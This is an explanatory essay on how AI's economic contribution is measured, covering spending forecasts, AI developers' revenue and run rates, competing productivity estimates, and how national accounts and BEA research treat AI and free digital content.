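Some of the growth also comes from higher prices. Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise from $527.6 billion in 2026 to $957.2 billion in 2027, and gives "memflation", the rising cost of memory chips, as one of the reasons. Scarce memory raises the price of a server, and therefore total spending, without increasing what the server can do.

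The totals change a lot between editions, even for years that are over. In September 2025 Gartner put that year's AI spending at $1.48 trillion, and by May 2026 it had raised the figure to $1.76 trillion. Gartner rearranged its categories between the two editions, so readers can't tell from the published tables how much of the extra $286 billion came from new information and how much from new definitions.

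### One customer's dollar, several sales

Suppose a retailer pays $100 for an app that translates its product descriptions. The app company pays a model developer $60 to use its model. The developer pays a cloud company $40 for the computing power to run the model. Of that $40, $25 covers the cost of chips the cloud company bought from a chip maker. For simplicity, suppose the chip maker buys nothing.

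| | Receives | Pays its supplier | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| App company | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model developer | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Cloud company | $40 | $25 | $15 |
| Chip maker | $25 | $0 | $25 |
| Total | $225 | $125 | $100 |

The retailer spent $100, but the four companies have sales of $225. In Gartner's forecast, the app would fit under software, the model under generative AI models, and the rented computing and the chips under infrastructure. If a separate company built the servers, there would be a fifth sale.

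Gartner may remove some of this overlap before it publishes, but its press releases don't show whether it does. In the September 2025 table, chips ($209 billion), servers ($268 billion), rented computing ($18 billion) and models ($14 billion) are separate lines, and the lines add up exactly to the total, so Gartner must have made any deduction within individual lines. If it made none, and every one of those chips ended up in a server, phone or PC that it also counted, then the chips alone inflate the total by $209 billion, about 14 percent of it. This makes the total hard to interpret, though a chip maker or a software firm can still use the line for its own market.

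The payments in the example may also come years apart. A cloud company buys chips before it has customers for them and then uses them for years, so the chip maker might have received its $25 in 2026, while the retailer's $100 might not arrive until 2028, if at all. (Official accounts treat such purchases as investment, which complicates the link to GDP.) Gartner's John-David Lovelock said in May that technology companies and "hyperscalers", the largest cloud providers, have driven most of the spending so far. Much of the $2.7 trillion for 2026 is therefore spending made in the hope that customers will pay later.

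### Spending on the models themselves

A narrower Gartner category avoids most of this. In July 2025, Gartner forecast that customers would spend $14.2 billion on generative AI models that year. This figure excludes what developers pay to build and run the models. About $13.1 billion of the forecast total was for foundation models, which developers train on huge amounts of data for many different tasks. The other $1.1 billion was for specialised models, trained or adjusted on data from one industry or business process.

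A few months earlier, Gartner had forecast $644 billion of generative AI spending for 2025, and in September it forecast nearly $1.5 trillion for all AI. A writer who wanted a number for "AI in 2025" could therefore have cited any of three Gartner figures, the largest more than 100 times the smallest.

In July 2026 Gartner revised its 2025 figure for the narrow category down to $13.0 billion and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026. That forecast can't be the world's spending on AI developers' products in any ordinary sense, because Anthropic alone earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Gartner presumably counts a good part of that revenue elsewhere, perhaps under software or under agents and assistants, but it doesn't explain where it draws the line.

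### What the developers earn

Developers' own accounts are firmer, at least for Anthropic, which had to publish them before selling shares to the public. Its filing shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI is still private, but a person familiar with the matter told The Information that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter (*OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*).

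The figures that circulate most are larger because companies and reporters prefer the annualised run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12 or a recent quarter's multiplied by four. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion back into monthly revenue of about $5.4 billion.

When a company is growing this fast, its run rate is very different from its revenue for the year. Anthropic's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 works out at about $4.7 billion, a run rate of roughly $19 billion. Its third quarter gives a run rate of $68 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, revenue for the calendar year would be about $50 billion, well above the first run rate and well below the second.

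OpenAI's recent history shows how loose these numbers can be. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), the company had indicated a September run rate of $70 billion before giving investors the lower figure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier. A $50 billion run rate is consistent with third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, because revenue rose between July and September. But a reader who saw only the run rate would not know that growth had since stopped for two months.

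A run rate taken at a seasonal peak is even worse. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a figure that OpenAI's chief financial officer gave for the days after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Before the holiday period, the advertising business had a run rate of $2 billion. If it earned at the $3 billion rate for one month and the $2 billion rate for the other 11, its revenue for the year would be about $2.1 billion.

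### Sales through cloud companies

Many customers buy Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell them on their cloud platforms and keep part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20 (an invented share), Anthropic could report revenue of $100 and a cost of $20 (gross reporting) or revenue of $80 (net reporting). Its profit is the same either way. Under American accounting rules, the choice depends on whether Anthropic controls the service until the customer gets it or the cloud company is the real seller.

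*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic reports its sales through cloud companies gross, before subtracting the cloud companies' cut. The difference between gross and net revenue depends on the share of sales made this way and the size of the cut. If a third of the $17 billion came through the cloud companies and they kept a fifth of it, net revenue would be $15.9 billion. That gap is enough to distort a comparison with a rival that reports net revenue. Adding Anthropic's revenue to the cloud companies' revenue could also count some of the same money twice.

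Some of the money also returns to the companies that collected it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, and by Rijo's count Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion for computing. When a customer pays Amazon $100 to use one of these models, the money can pass to Anthropic and partly back to Amazon for the computers that ran the model.

Anthropic's total commitments, mostly for computing and related infrastructure, come to about $895 billion. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company must be counting on much more growth. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The loss was partly due to expensive computing bought at short notice and partly to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

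According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Customers who would have paid the old prices saved that amount, but it appears in the accounts as slower revenue growth.

### How McKinsey got to trillions

McKinsey's figure comes from *The economic potential of generative AI*, a 2023 report by Michael Chui and colleagues. They collected 63 use cases, specific ways for a business to apply the technology, such as drafting replies to customers or writing code. For each one they estimated how much it could save or earn, usually as a share of what companies already spend on that kind of work. In customer care, they put the potential gain at 30 to 45 percent of current costs. They then scaled these estimates up to the whole world and added them together, for a total of $2.6 trillion to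 $4.4 trillion a year. About three-quarters of that came from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development.

The range is an estimate of potential value. It assumes that businesses have put these uses into practice, and it doesn't say by when. Gains to individual businesses also don't always add up to gains for the economy. If a shoe company uses AI to write better advertisements and takes customers from a competitor, some of its extra sales are the competitor's loss.

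The same report has a second estimate, which is closer to a forecast but which journalists quoted much less. Chui and colleagues thought generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity, or output per hour of work, through 2040, depending on how fast businesses adopt it and what workers do with the time it frees.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) started from the economy as a whole and used Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, if a technology makes a task cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital together) rises by roughly the percentage saved on that task times the task's share of GDP. For example, a 10 percent saving on work that makes up 5 percent of GDP raises productivity by roughly 0.5 percent. The theorem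 holds for small changes.

So Acemoglu needed two numbers. For the share of tasks, he took an estimate by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which implies that about 20 percent of work in the American economy is exposed to AI. Exposed work isn't always worth automating, however. Svanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, had looked at computer vision and found that it would pay to automate about 23 percent of the exposed work. Acemoglu applied that fraction to AI in general:

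20% × 23% = 4.6%

For the saving, he averaged the results of early studies of office writing and customer support, which gave 27 percent of labour costs. Labour is only a little over half the cost of the tasks in question (about 53.5 percent), so the saving on the whole cost is smaller:

27% × 53.5% ≈ 14.4%

Multiplying the two gives the answer:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

That is the total gain over the decade. In a $30 trillion economy, it would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the early studies involved tasks that are easy to learn and check, and he lowered the estimate to 0.53 percent to allow for harder ones. GDP could rise more than productivity, by roughly 1 to 1.6 percent over the ten years, because companies would also invest in new equipment.

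The arithmetic is right, and anyone who dislikes the result can see which number to argue with:

| Share of tasks | Saving on each | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% |
| 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% |

The 23 percent seems the weakest figure. A factory may have to pay to train a vision system to spot its own defective parts, which isn't worth it for a small factory. A general language model needs much less task-specific training, and the price of using one has fallen sharply since 2020. The cost of fitting AI into a company's work hasn't fallen as sharply, so it would also be rash to jump to 20 percent. The 27 percent is also dated, since the tools in those early studies could do far less than current ones.

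### Why Goldman Sachs got so much more

*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Briggs and Kodnani, 2023), a Goldman Sachs research note, projected that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years. It also projected about 1.5 percentage points of extra US labour productivity growth a year in the decade after widespread adoption. That compounds to about 16 percent over the decade.

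The 1.5 is an annual rate and Acemoglu's 0.66 covers ten years, so comparing them directly, as people often do, makes the gap look much smaller than it is. The two figures also measure different kinds of productivity. *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, a 2024 Goldman Sachs publication, includes interviews with both sides and allows a fairer comparison. In it, Briggs put the ten-year gain in total factor productivity at 9.2 percent, and Acemoglu put it at 0.53 percent.

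Much of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will take on. Briggs and Kodnani assumed that AI could eventually automate about a quarter of all work, more than five times Acemoglu's share. Using 25 percent in Acemoglu's formula, with his assumed savings unchanged, gives 3.6 percent, which is a large increase but still less than half of 9.2 percent.

The rest depends largely on what happens to people whose work AI does. Acemoglu's calculation covers existing tasks getting cheaper. Briggs and Kodnani also assumed that most displaced workers find other jobs and produce something there, and that AI creates new tasks that make the remaining workers more productive, as earlier technologies did. The historical record supports these assumptions over long periods, but it is much less certain that they will hold within ten years. A bookkeeper who loses a job at 58, for example, may not move into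 another occupation.

Acemoglu also argues that new tasks can be harmful. For example, companies could use AI to make social media more manipulative and earn money from products that leave their users worse off. His illustrative calculation is that such activity could raise measured GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. These figures are only as reliable as the social media research behind them, but they are a reason not to treat even a correct GDP forecast as a forecast of benefit.

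### What has happened to productivity since

All three projections predate AI agents that can do long pieces of work. Some evidence has come in since then, and it shows that American productivity has picked up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in January 2026 that output per hour had grown at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly figures are volatile, though, and the increase over the same quarter a year earlier was 1.9 percent.

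In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that a productivity take-off from AI had become visible. After officials sharply reduced their count of new jobs, he estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. But part of his case was that GDP seemed to be growing at 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. The first official estimate, published within days, was 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown. He may still be right about the trend, but the episode shows that figures only weeks old are a shaky basis for judging a technology's effect.

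Even perfect data on productivity wouldn't show how much of a rise was due to AI, because companies also invested heavily, hired cautiously and reorganised after the pandemic. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) tried to estimate AI's contribution by asking workers how much time it saved them. The reported savings equalled 1.6 percent of all working hours in the United States, including those of people who don't use AI. If that time went into producing more, generative AI could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. By mid-2025, productivity was about 1.9 percent above its pre-pandemic trend, a large enough rise to include an effect of that size.

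If they are right, AI achieved more in under three years than Acemoglu expected in ten, though his measure is slightly different. That is far from certain, because people are not very good at judging how much time they save, and a worker who finishes a report an hour early may spend the hour on something that never shows up in output.

Newer projections mostly fall between the old extremes. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in September 2025 that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. In November 2025, Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, applied the same theorem Acemoglu had used to time savings estimated from 100,000 conversations with its own model. It estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Two months later, it lowered that estimate to about 1 point after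 accounting for tasks the model fails at.

These calculations assume that businesses will use AI for the tasks it can do. In May 2026 Lovelock thought that most still had "limited appetite" for disruptive change and preferred small improvements in efficiency. A company can pay for AI, and add to Gartner's total, long before the AI changes how anyone works.

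## How does AI appear in GDP, and what does GDP leave out?

GDP includes a good deal of AI, but no line in the US accounts shows how much. BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the tables behind GDP have thousands of product categories, including three for different types of circular saw blade, but none for AI alone. Statisticians count AI chips with other chips and AI software with other software. What a particular use of AI adds to GDP depends on who pays for it and how statisticians handle its price.

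### Three translations in the accounts

Suppose an economy produces only 920 loaves of bread at $1 each and one translated birth certificate, for which a family pays $80. Its GDP is $1,000. The next year, an app produces an equally good translation for $1, the translator goes to work in the bakery, and the family spends the $79 it saves on 79 more loaves. Nominal GDP is still $1,000, with $1 for the translation and $999 for bread.

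Real GDP, which leaves out the effect of price changes, has risen. At the first year's prices, output grew from $1,000 to $1,079, or 7.9 percent. At the second year's prices, it grew from $921 to $1,000, or 8.6 percent. BEA averages these two growth rates, which gives 8.2 percent here.

Statisticians get that result only if they treat the app's page and the translator's page as the same product and record a price drop from $80 to $1. They might instead treat the app as a new product and compare only the price of bread, which hasn't changed. With output at $1,000 and prices unchanged, they would then record no growth.

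The effect on GDP also depends on whether the translator finds other work. If not, nobody bakes the extra bread, and nominal GDP drops to $921.

| | Nominal GDP | Real GDP, if statisticians record the price fall | Real GDP, if they miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator moves to the bakery | 0% | +8.2% | 0% |
| Translator finds no other work | −7.9% | 0% | −7.9% |

In the bottom right corner, the official figures would show a deep recession in an economy that produces exactly what it did before. The 8.2 percent in the top row comes from the additional bread. (In practice people would also order more pages at $1, and those would count too.)

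The manufacturer's $1,000 manual is counted differently, because a translation that a firm buys is an intermediate input. If the translation's price drops to $10 and the manufacturer still sells $100,000 of machines, the manufacturer's value added rises by $990, the translation businesses' value added falls by $990, and GDP doesn't change. If competition then forces the manufacturer to cut its prices by a total of $990, nominal GDP falls but real GDP doesn't, because the number of machines is the same. Real GDP grows once the people who used to translate manuals produce something else.

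A mistake about the price of translation distorts GDP less here. Statisticians who miss a drop in that price will record too little output for the translators and too few inputs for the manufacturer. They will wrongly conclude that translation collapsed while manufacturing became more efficient, but the two errors cancel, so total GDP will be right as long as they have the price of the machines right.

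The third translation, on a free phone app, adds nothing to household consumption. If the app carries advertisements, the advertiser's payment is an intermediate input too, and it counts toward GDP only as part of the price of whatever the advertiser sells. When a family switches from an $80 page to a free one, statisticians have no new price to compare with the old one. The last column of the table shows that measured real GDP in this tiny economy then does not rise at all, although a fall from $80 to $1 can raise it by 8.2 percent.

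Adding AI to paid software can raise its price. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because vendors have added AI features. Suppose an office program goes from $20 to $25 a month and now translates documents. Statisticians can treat the extra $5 as inflation, which leaves real output per subscription unchanged, or as payment for a better product, which raises real output per subscription by 25 percent. Subscribers who never translate documents would presumably be paying more for no added benefit.

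### Data centres and imported chips

AI's clearest effect on American GDP so far comes from building data centres. Measured by spending, GDP is consumption plus investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. If a cloud company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips and servers, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. The formula subtracts imports to remove foreign production already counted in investment, not because imports harm the economy.

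Much of the hardware comes from abroad. American companies design most AI chips, but Asian firms such as TSMC and Samsung manufacture most of them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). The paper also reports that American investment in computers and related equipment rose at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025.

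Investment in this equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate, reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026). Growth rates in GDP releases normally exclude price changes. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent that quarter, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026). Together, the two rates imply that spending on this equipment, including price increases, grew at an annual rate of about 55 percent.

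Working out the net effect takes some guesswork. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve, estimate it in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP times its growth rate, so one that makes up 1 percent of GDP and grows by 37.4 percent adds about 0.37 percentage points. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. They scale down the trade figures because households buy some of the imported computers. The scaling is based on capital goods' share of imports and exports of capital and consumer goods.

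By this method, AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth between the start of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but its net contribution varied a lot. In quarters when imports jumped, they offset much of the investment's contribution.

Imports seem to have cancelled nearly all of AI investment's contribution to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors, and finds contributions of about the same size with opposite signs. Real GDP grew at a 4.3 percent rate that quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), so on this measure almost all of the growth came from other sources. The comparison probably understates AI's part because it leaves out data-centre buildings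 and power stations, and because some of the imported equipment may still have been in warehouses, where statisticians count it as inventory.

Adding up contributions also doesn't show what the economy would have looked like without the data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, tries to answer that with the large economic model the Federal Reserve uses. He estimates that the construction boom alone has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or $90 billion in a $30 trillion economy. Adding the stock market boom that came with it, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the estimate to 0.6 percent.

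The model allows for the Federal Reserve raising interest rates when demand is too strong, which discourages other investment, such as housing. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter. Furman stresses that this is only one model, and he leaves out any productivity gain from using AI. Still, 0.3 percent seems a better estimate of what the construction itself has added than the gross investment figures, which don't account for imports or for the housing that higher rates discouraged.

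Other researchers count different spending as AI investment. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) follows the same boom for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. According to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), the bank's researchers use information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction. These categories don't separate AI servers from ordinary office computers. Company accounts don't isolate AI spending well either. Amazon is consistently the largest spender among the big technology companies, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, and much of the rest was for warehouses and deliveries.

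GDP counts investment in a data centre as it is built, even if nobody ever uses it. Once the centre opens, GDP also counts what households and foreign customers pay for its services. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that, at the prices and rates of use they observed, sales from the new centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment did. But GDP is a gross measure, so statisticians don't subtract the wear on equipment. If a company replaces $60 million of chips after a few years just to keep serving the same customers, the full cost of the replacement counts as new investment.

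### The 2025 international rules

Countries compile GDP according to the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international rulebook. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new edition in March 2025, and many countries plan to switch to it around 2030. The new edition classes AI as a type of software and recommends that countries show it separately within that category, for the first time.

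The new edition also treats data as an asset that businesses produce. Suppose a translation company pays its staff $1 million to collect pairs of matching sentences in two languages, which it will use for several years to train its software. Most of that spending was a running cost under the old rules, but the new rules treat it as investment, usually valued at what the data cost to produce. The change makes GDP $1 million higher but leaves the company and its customers no better off.

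The SNA still excludes free digital products, such as translations, searches and chatbot answers, from GDP, though it encourages countries to estimate their value in supplementary accounts. This keeps GDP close to the money that people earn and governments can tax, and tracking that money is a large part of GDP's purpose.

Even with the new categories, a lot of spending around AI will still count as a running cost. Companies have to retrain staff and reorganise their work before they benefit much from AI, and official figures capture this kind of investment poorly. Brookings' *Counting AI* cites AI's intangible nature as one reason its economic impact is underestimated.

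### BEA's comparison of industries

For activities that cut across industries, BEA sometimes compiles a satellite account, a separate set of figures consistent with GDP. It has compiled them for outdoor recreation and for the marine economy, which came to 1.8 percent of GDP in 2022. In the AI account that Highfill and colleagues describe, BEA would pick the relevant product categories, estimate how much of each is AI, and then calculate the value added and jobs involved. Estimating the AI share is the hard step because it depends on data from private firms or on company accounts.

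BEA's director, Arora (2026), announced in June that the bureau would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year. In late November, BEA still listed the statistics as planned. It listed them under "super intelligence", the term President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

BEA economists Highfill and Samuels have looked for signs of AI in existing industry data. They first compared growth and productivity in industries that use AI heavily with growth and productivity in other industries. They then compared costs and prices in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026). They ranked 61 private industries by how much AI their sectors reported using in a Census Bureau survey and called the top quarter AI-intensive. They treated 1997 to 2021 as the years before significant AI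 use, and asked whether prices and costs in the AI-intensive industries departed from their earlier pattern in 2022 and 2023.

In 2022 and 2023, prices rose by about 2.3 percent a year in AI-intensive industries and 5.6 percent in other industries. After allowing for earlier differences between industries, Highfill and Samuels estimate that AI-intensive industries' prices grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than they otherwise would have. Labour's share of costs also fell in these industries, while the shares of capital and materials rose.

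If AI caused this, it would be important, because much of the gain from cheaper manuals would reach the public through lower prices. But Highfill and Samuels say they haven't shown cause, and the timing makes it doubtful. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Energy and food prices had jumped that year for reasons unrelated to AI, which probably affected the prices charged by farms and airlines more than those charged by software companies and banks. The economists found similar results when they picked out the industries that were using AI in 2018, well before chatbots caught on. The pattern is therefore less likely to be a fluke of one year's survey, but this also suggests that the industries may simply differ in other ways.

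### Free AI as barter

A third BEA project takes on the free phone app. In *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (2026), Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik treat free content as one side of a trade. The user gets a translation or a television programme and pays for it by looking at advertisements or handing over personal data. If a soap company pays $100 to advertise next to a free chatbot, the calculation goes roughly like this:

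1. Start with the $100 of advertising revenue. A free chatbot that exists to promote a paid version may have no advertisers, so in that case start with what it costs to provide.
2. Subtract costs that produce no content, such as the staff who sell the advertising. For digital media these are about a quarter of revenue, which leaves $75 of content.
3. Divide the content between work and private use, mostly according to how people spend their time online. If a third of the use is for work, such as a salesperson translating a customer's question, then $25 is an intermediate input for businesses and adds nothing to GDP.
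4. Add the other $50 to household consumption, and so to nominal GDP. To balance the accounts, record $50 of income that households "earn" by viewing advertisements.
5. Use a price index for the content to convert these amounts into real output.

By this method, American businesses provided $1,489 billion of free content in 2025, a total that includes broadcasting, ordinary websites and the marketing that companies produce themselves as well as AI. Counting the part that households use in GDP would have raised real GDP growth by 0.04 percentage points a year from 1929 to 1995, 0.09 points from 1995 to 2022, and 0.22 points from 2022 to 2025. BEA's *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity* puts the matching increases in productivity growth at 0.01 points a year from 1948 to 1995, then 0.08 and 0.18 points in the two later periods.

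Nakamura and colleagues think that AI probably explains the jump after 2022. The extra growth would have left GDP about 0.7 percent higher by 2025, or roughly $200 billion in a $30 trillion economy. Most of this comes from the price index in the last step. Between 2015 and 2025, free content adds 0.03 percentage points a year to nominal growth but 0.15 to real growth.

The price index for AI content falls by 41 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, relative to other prices. It averages the price of cloud computing, which has been fairly stable, with a measure based on the size of the datasets used to train AI models. These datasets have doubled about every eight months, or grown 2.8-fold a year. If a model trained on 2.8 times as much data counts as 2.8 times as much software for the same money, the price of software has fallen by about 65 percent a year. Averaging that with a stable price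 for cloud computing gives a fall of almost exactly 41 percent.

The amount of training data is a weak measure of quality. Doubling it doesn't make a translation twice as good, and a model can improve without more data. Nakamura and colleagues call their estimates preliminary and acknowledge that they rest on strong assumptions about prices. It is safer to conclude that official figures miss some growth, but that nobody can yet say with much confidence how much of it is due to AI.

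They also point out that the SNA already includes transactions in which no money changes hands. For instance, statisticians estimate the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves and the value of bank services that carry no fee. Adding free apps would therefore be less radical than it sounds. However, statisticians can base a homeowner's imputed rent on what similar houses rent for, while they have no observed price for an hour of looking at advertisements.

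The method values free content at what it costs to produce, as national accountants usually do when there is no price. In the imaginary town where 1,000 free pages cost $1 each to make, the method would add at most $1,000 to GDP, although the pages give their readers $50,000 of consumer surplus. Nakamura and colleagues say their paper isn't about welfare, whereas Brynjolfsson's GDP-B tries to add a measure of users' benefit. Valued at cost, free digital content accounts for only about 3 percent of the economy, although Americans now spend nearly a third of their time online.

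Neither figure includes what people make for each other without pay, such as subtitles that fans write for foreign films. Nakamura and colleagues estimate this separately, at $407 billion in 2025. They value an hour of this work at $2.10 for 2014, based on a study of how access to Facebook affected students' later earnings. Valuing the hours at an average wage would make the total many times larger.

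### The AI economy as an island

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) calculate a GDP for AI alone. They imagine all American data centres and AI research on an island that buys electricity, labour and equipment from the human economy. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it buys.

One calculation of the value of AI computing starts with estimates of how much electricity AI data centres use. It uses the types of chips installed to convert that electricity into hours of computing, then multiplies the hours by the cost of renting the chips, which gives $219 billion for 2025. It assumes that half of the computing goes to training and research, which it counts as investment, and half to inference, which means running models to answer users. It then adds 50 percent to the inference half to get the value of the services.

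Training comes to $109.6 billion and services to $164.4 billion. Subtracting $23.2 billion for electricity and labour leaves $250.7 billion, about as much as the revenue of American passenger airlines.

The $164.4 billion is best read as an estimate of what the computing was worth at rental prices, not as money that AI companies received. It is more than 12 times Gartner's figure for spending on generative AI models in 2025, partly because Gartner's category is narrow. Korinek and McKelvey also deliberately include free use, and their method captures AI that technology companies run for their own use. They guessed the equal split between training and inference from scattered reports, and the markup is also a rough guess.

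The $250.7 billion also can't be added to ordinary GDP, which already includes the subscriptions households buy and, through the prices of what companies sell, the AI tools companies buy. Chips are also treated differently. The official accounts count a chip purchase as investment, but on the island it counts as both an import and an investment, which cancel out.

In nominal terms, the island's GDP grew by 145 percent in 2025. In real terms, Korinek and McKelvey have it growing by 2,658 percent. Both can be right because nominal output is quantity times price. Real output was 27.6 times as large as in 2024, and the average price was about 9 percent of what it had been:

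27.6 × 0.089 ≈ 2.45

After adjusting for price, an island that sold 2.45 times as much by value is counted as producing nearly 28 times as much by quantity. Whether the quantity figure is meaningful depends on how the price was measured.

For inference, Korinek and McKelvey used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models. Demirer and colleagues had sorted the models into tiers by their scores on standard tests and recorded the lowest price in each tier. The price of a given level of performance fell about 35-fold a year, or 97 percent. But users pay by length, and answers from newer models get about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell about 16-fold a year (35 divided by 2.2), or 94 percent. For training, Korinek and McKelvey used an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds a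 year.

The choice of index makes an enormous difference:

| Price index | Yearly fall in price | Output that the same spending buys a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Official indexes for fast-moving technology, at the extreme | 20–30% | 1.25 to 1.4 times as much |
| Nakamura and colleagues, AI content | 41% | 1.7 times |
| Korinek and McKelvey, training | 65% | About 3 times |
| Korinek and McKelvey, inference | 94% | About 16 times |

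These indexes cover somewhat different things, so they needn't agree. But if statisticians used the index in the second row for AI inference instead of the one in the last row, they would find much slower growth from the same spending.

### Cheaper computation and benefit

Korinek and McKelvey's index gives the island a real GDP of $31.2 trillion in 2025, in 2023 dollars, which is about the size of the American economy. Nobody would have paid 2023 prices for that much AI, so the figure doesn't measure benefit. Treating it as if it did would be like valuing the imaginary town's 950 cheap pages at the $80 a human translator charged.

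The measure can also grow with little or no change for the user. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses it to translate the same 100 short messages each time. A year later, the company spends just as much on computing but runs a newer model that scores far higher on tests. Output on Korinek and McKelvey's inference index has risen about 16-fold, but the user still gets 100 translations, perhaps with slightly fewer mistakes.

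Korinek and McKelvey accept much of this. They write that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, and that people use powerful models for simple tasks. They say they measure productive capacity, which may or may not make people better off. They calculate that the improvement in quality would have added 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of it had passed straight into final goods and services. They call this an upper bound, and it is surely far too high for those years. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on overall productivity still appeared small in mid-2026.

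The argument for tracking capacity anyway is that it might suddenly start to matter. Better chips and free websites made people more productive, but the gains were limited because people still had to do most of the work. AI might replace human work across much of the economy, and governments that depend on taxing wages would want advance warning. For this reason, Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, urge statistical agencies to start building AI satellite accounts now. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in other roles.) This is a good argument for counting computing power and its price, and it doesn't depend on the 2,658 percent figure, which is based on treating test scores as output.

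Cheaper computation brings the most benefit when it makes something affordable for the first time. In the imaginary town, the price of translating a page fell 94 percent, from $80 to $5, which raised consumer surplus by $43,125. Another 94 percent fall, to 30 cents, would raise it by about $4,600. A third, to just under 2 cents, would add only $282, because the townspeople would already be translating nearly everything they wanted to read.

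## How can everyday uses of AI be counted?

Every few years Google publishes a figure for how much people translate with its free tools. Turovsky (2016), in *Ten years of Google Translate*, reported more than 100 billion words a day. Google's *Twenty years of building for everyone* gave more than 143 billion words a day in 2018, and Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, gave around 1 trillion a month. The trillion sounds like the most, but converting all three to the same unit reverses the order:

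| | Words a month | Users | Words per user per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 trillion | Over 500 million | About 200 |
| 2018 | 4.3 trillion | Over 500 million | About 290 |
| 2026 | 1 trillion | Over 1 billion | About 33 |

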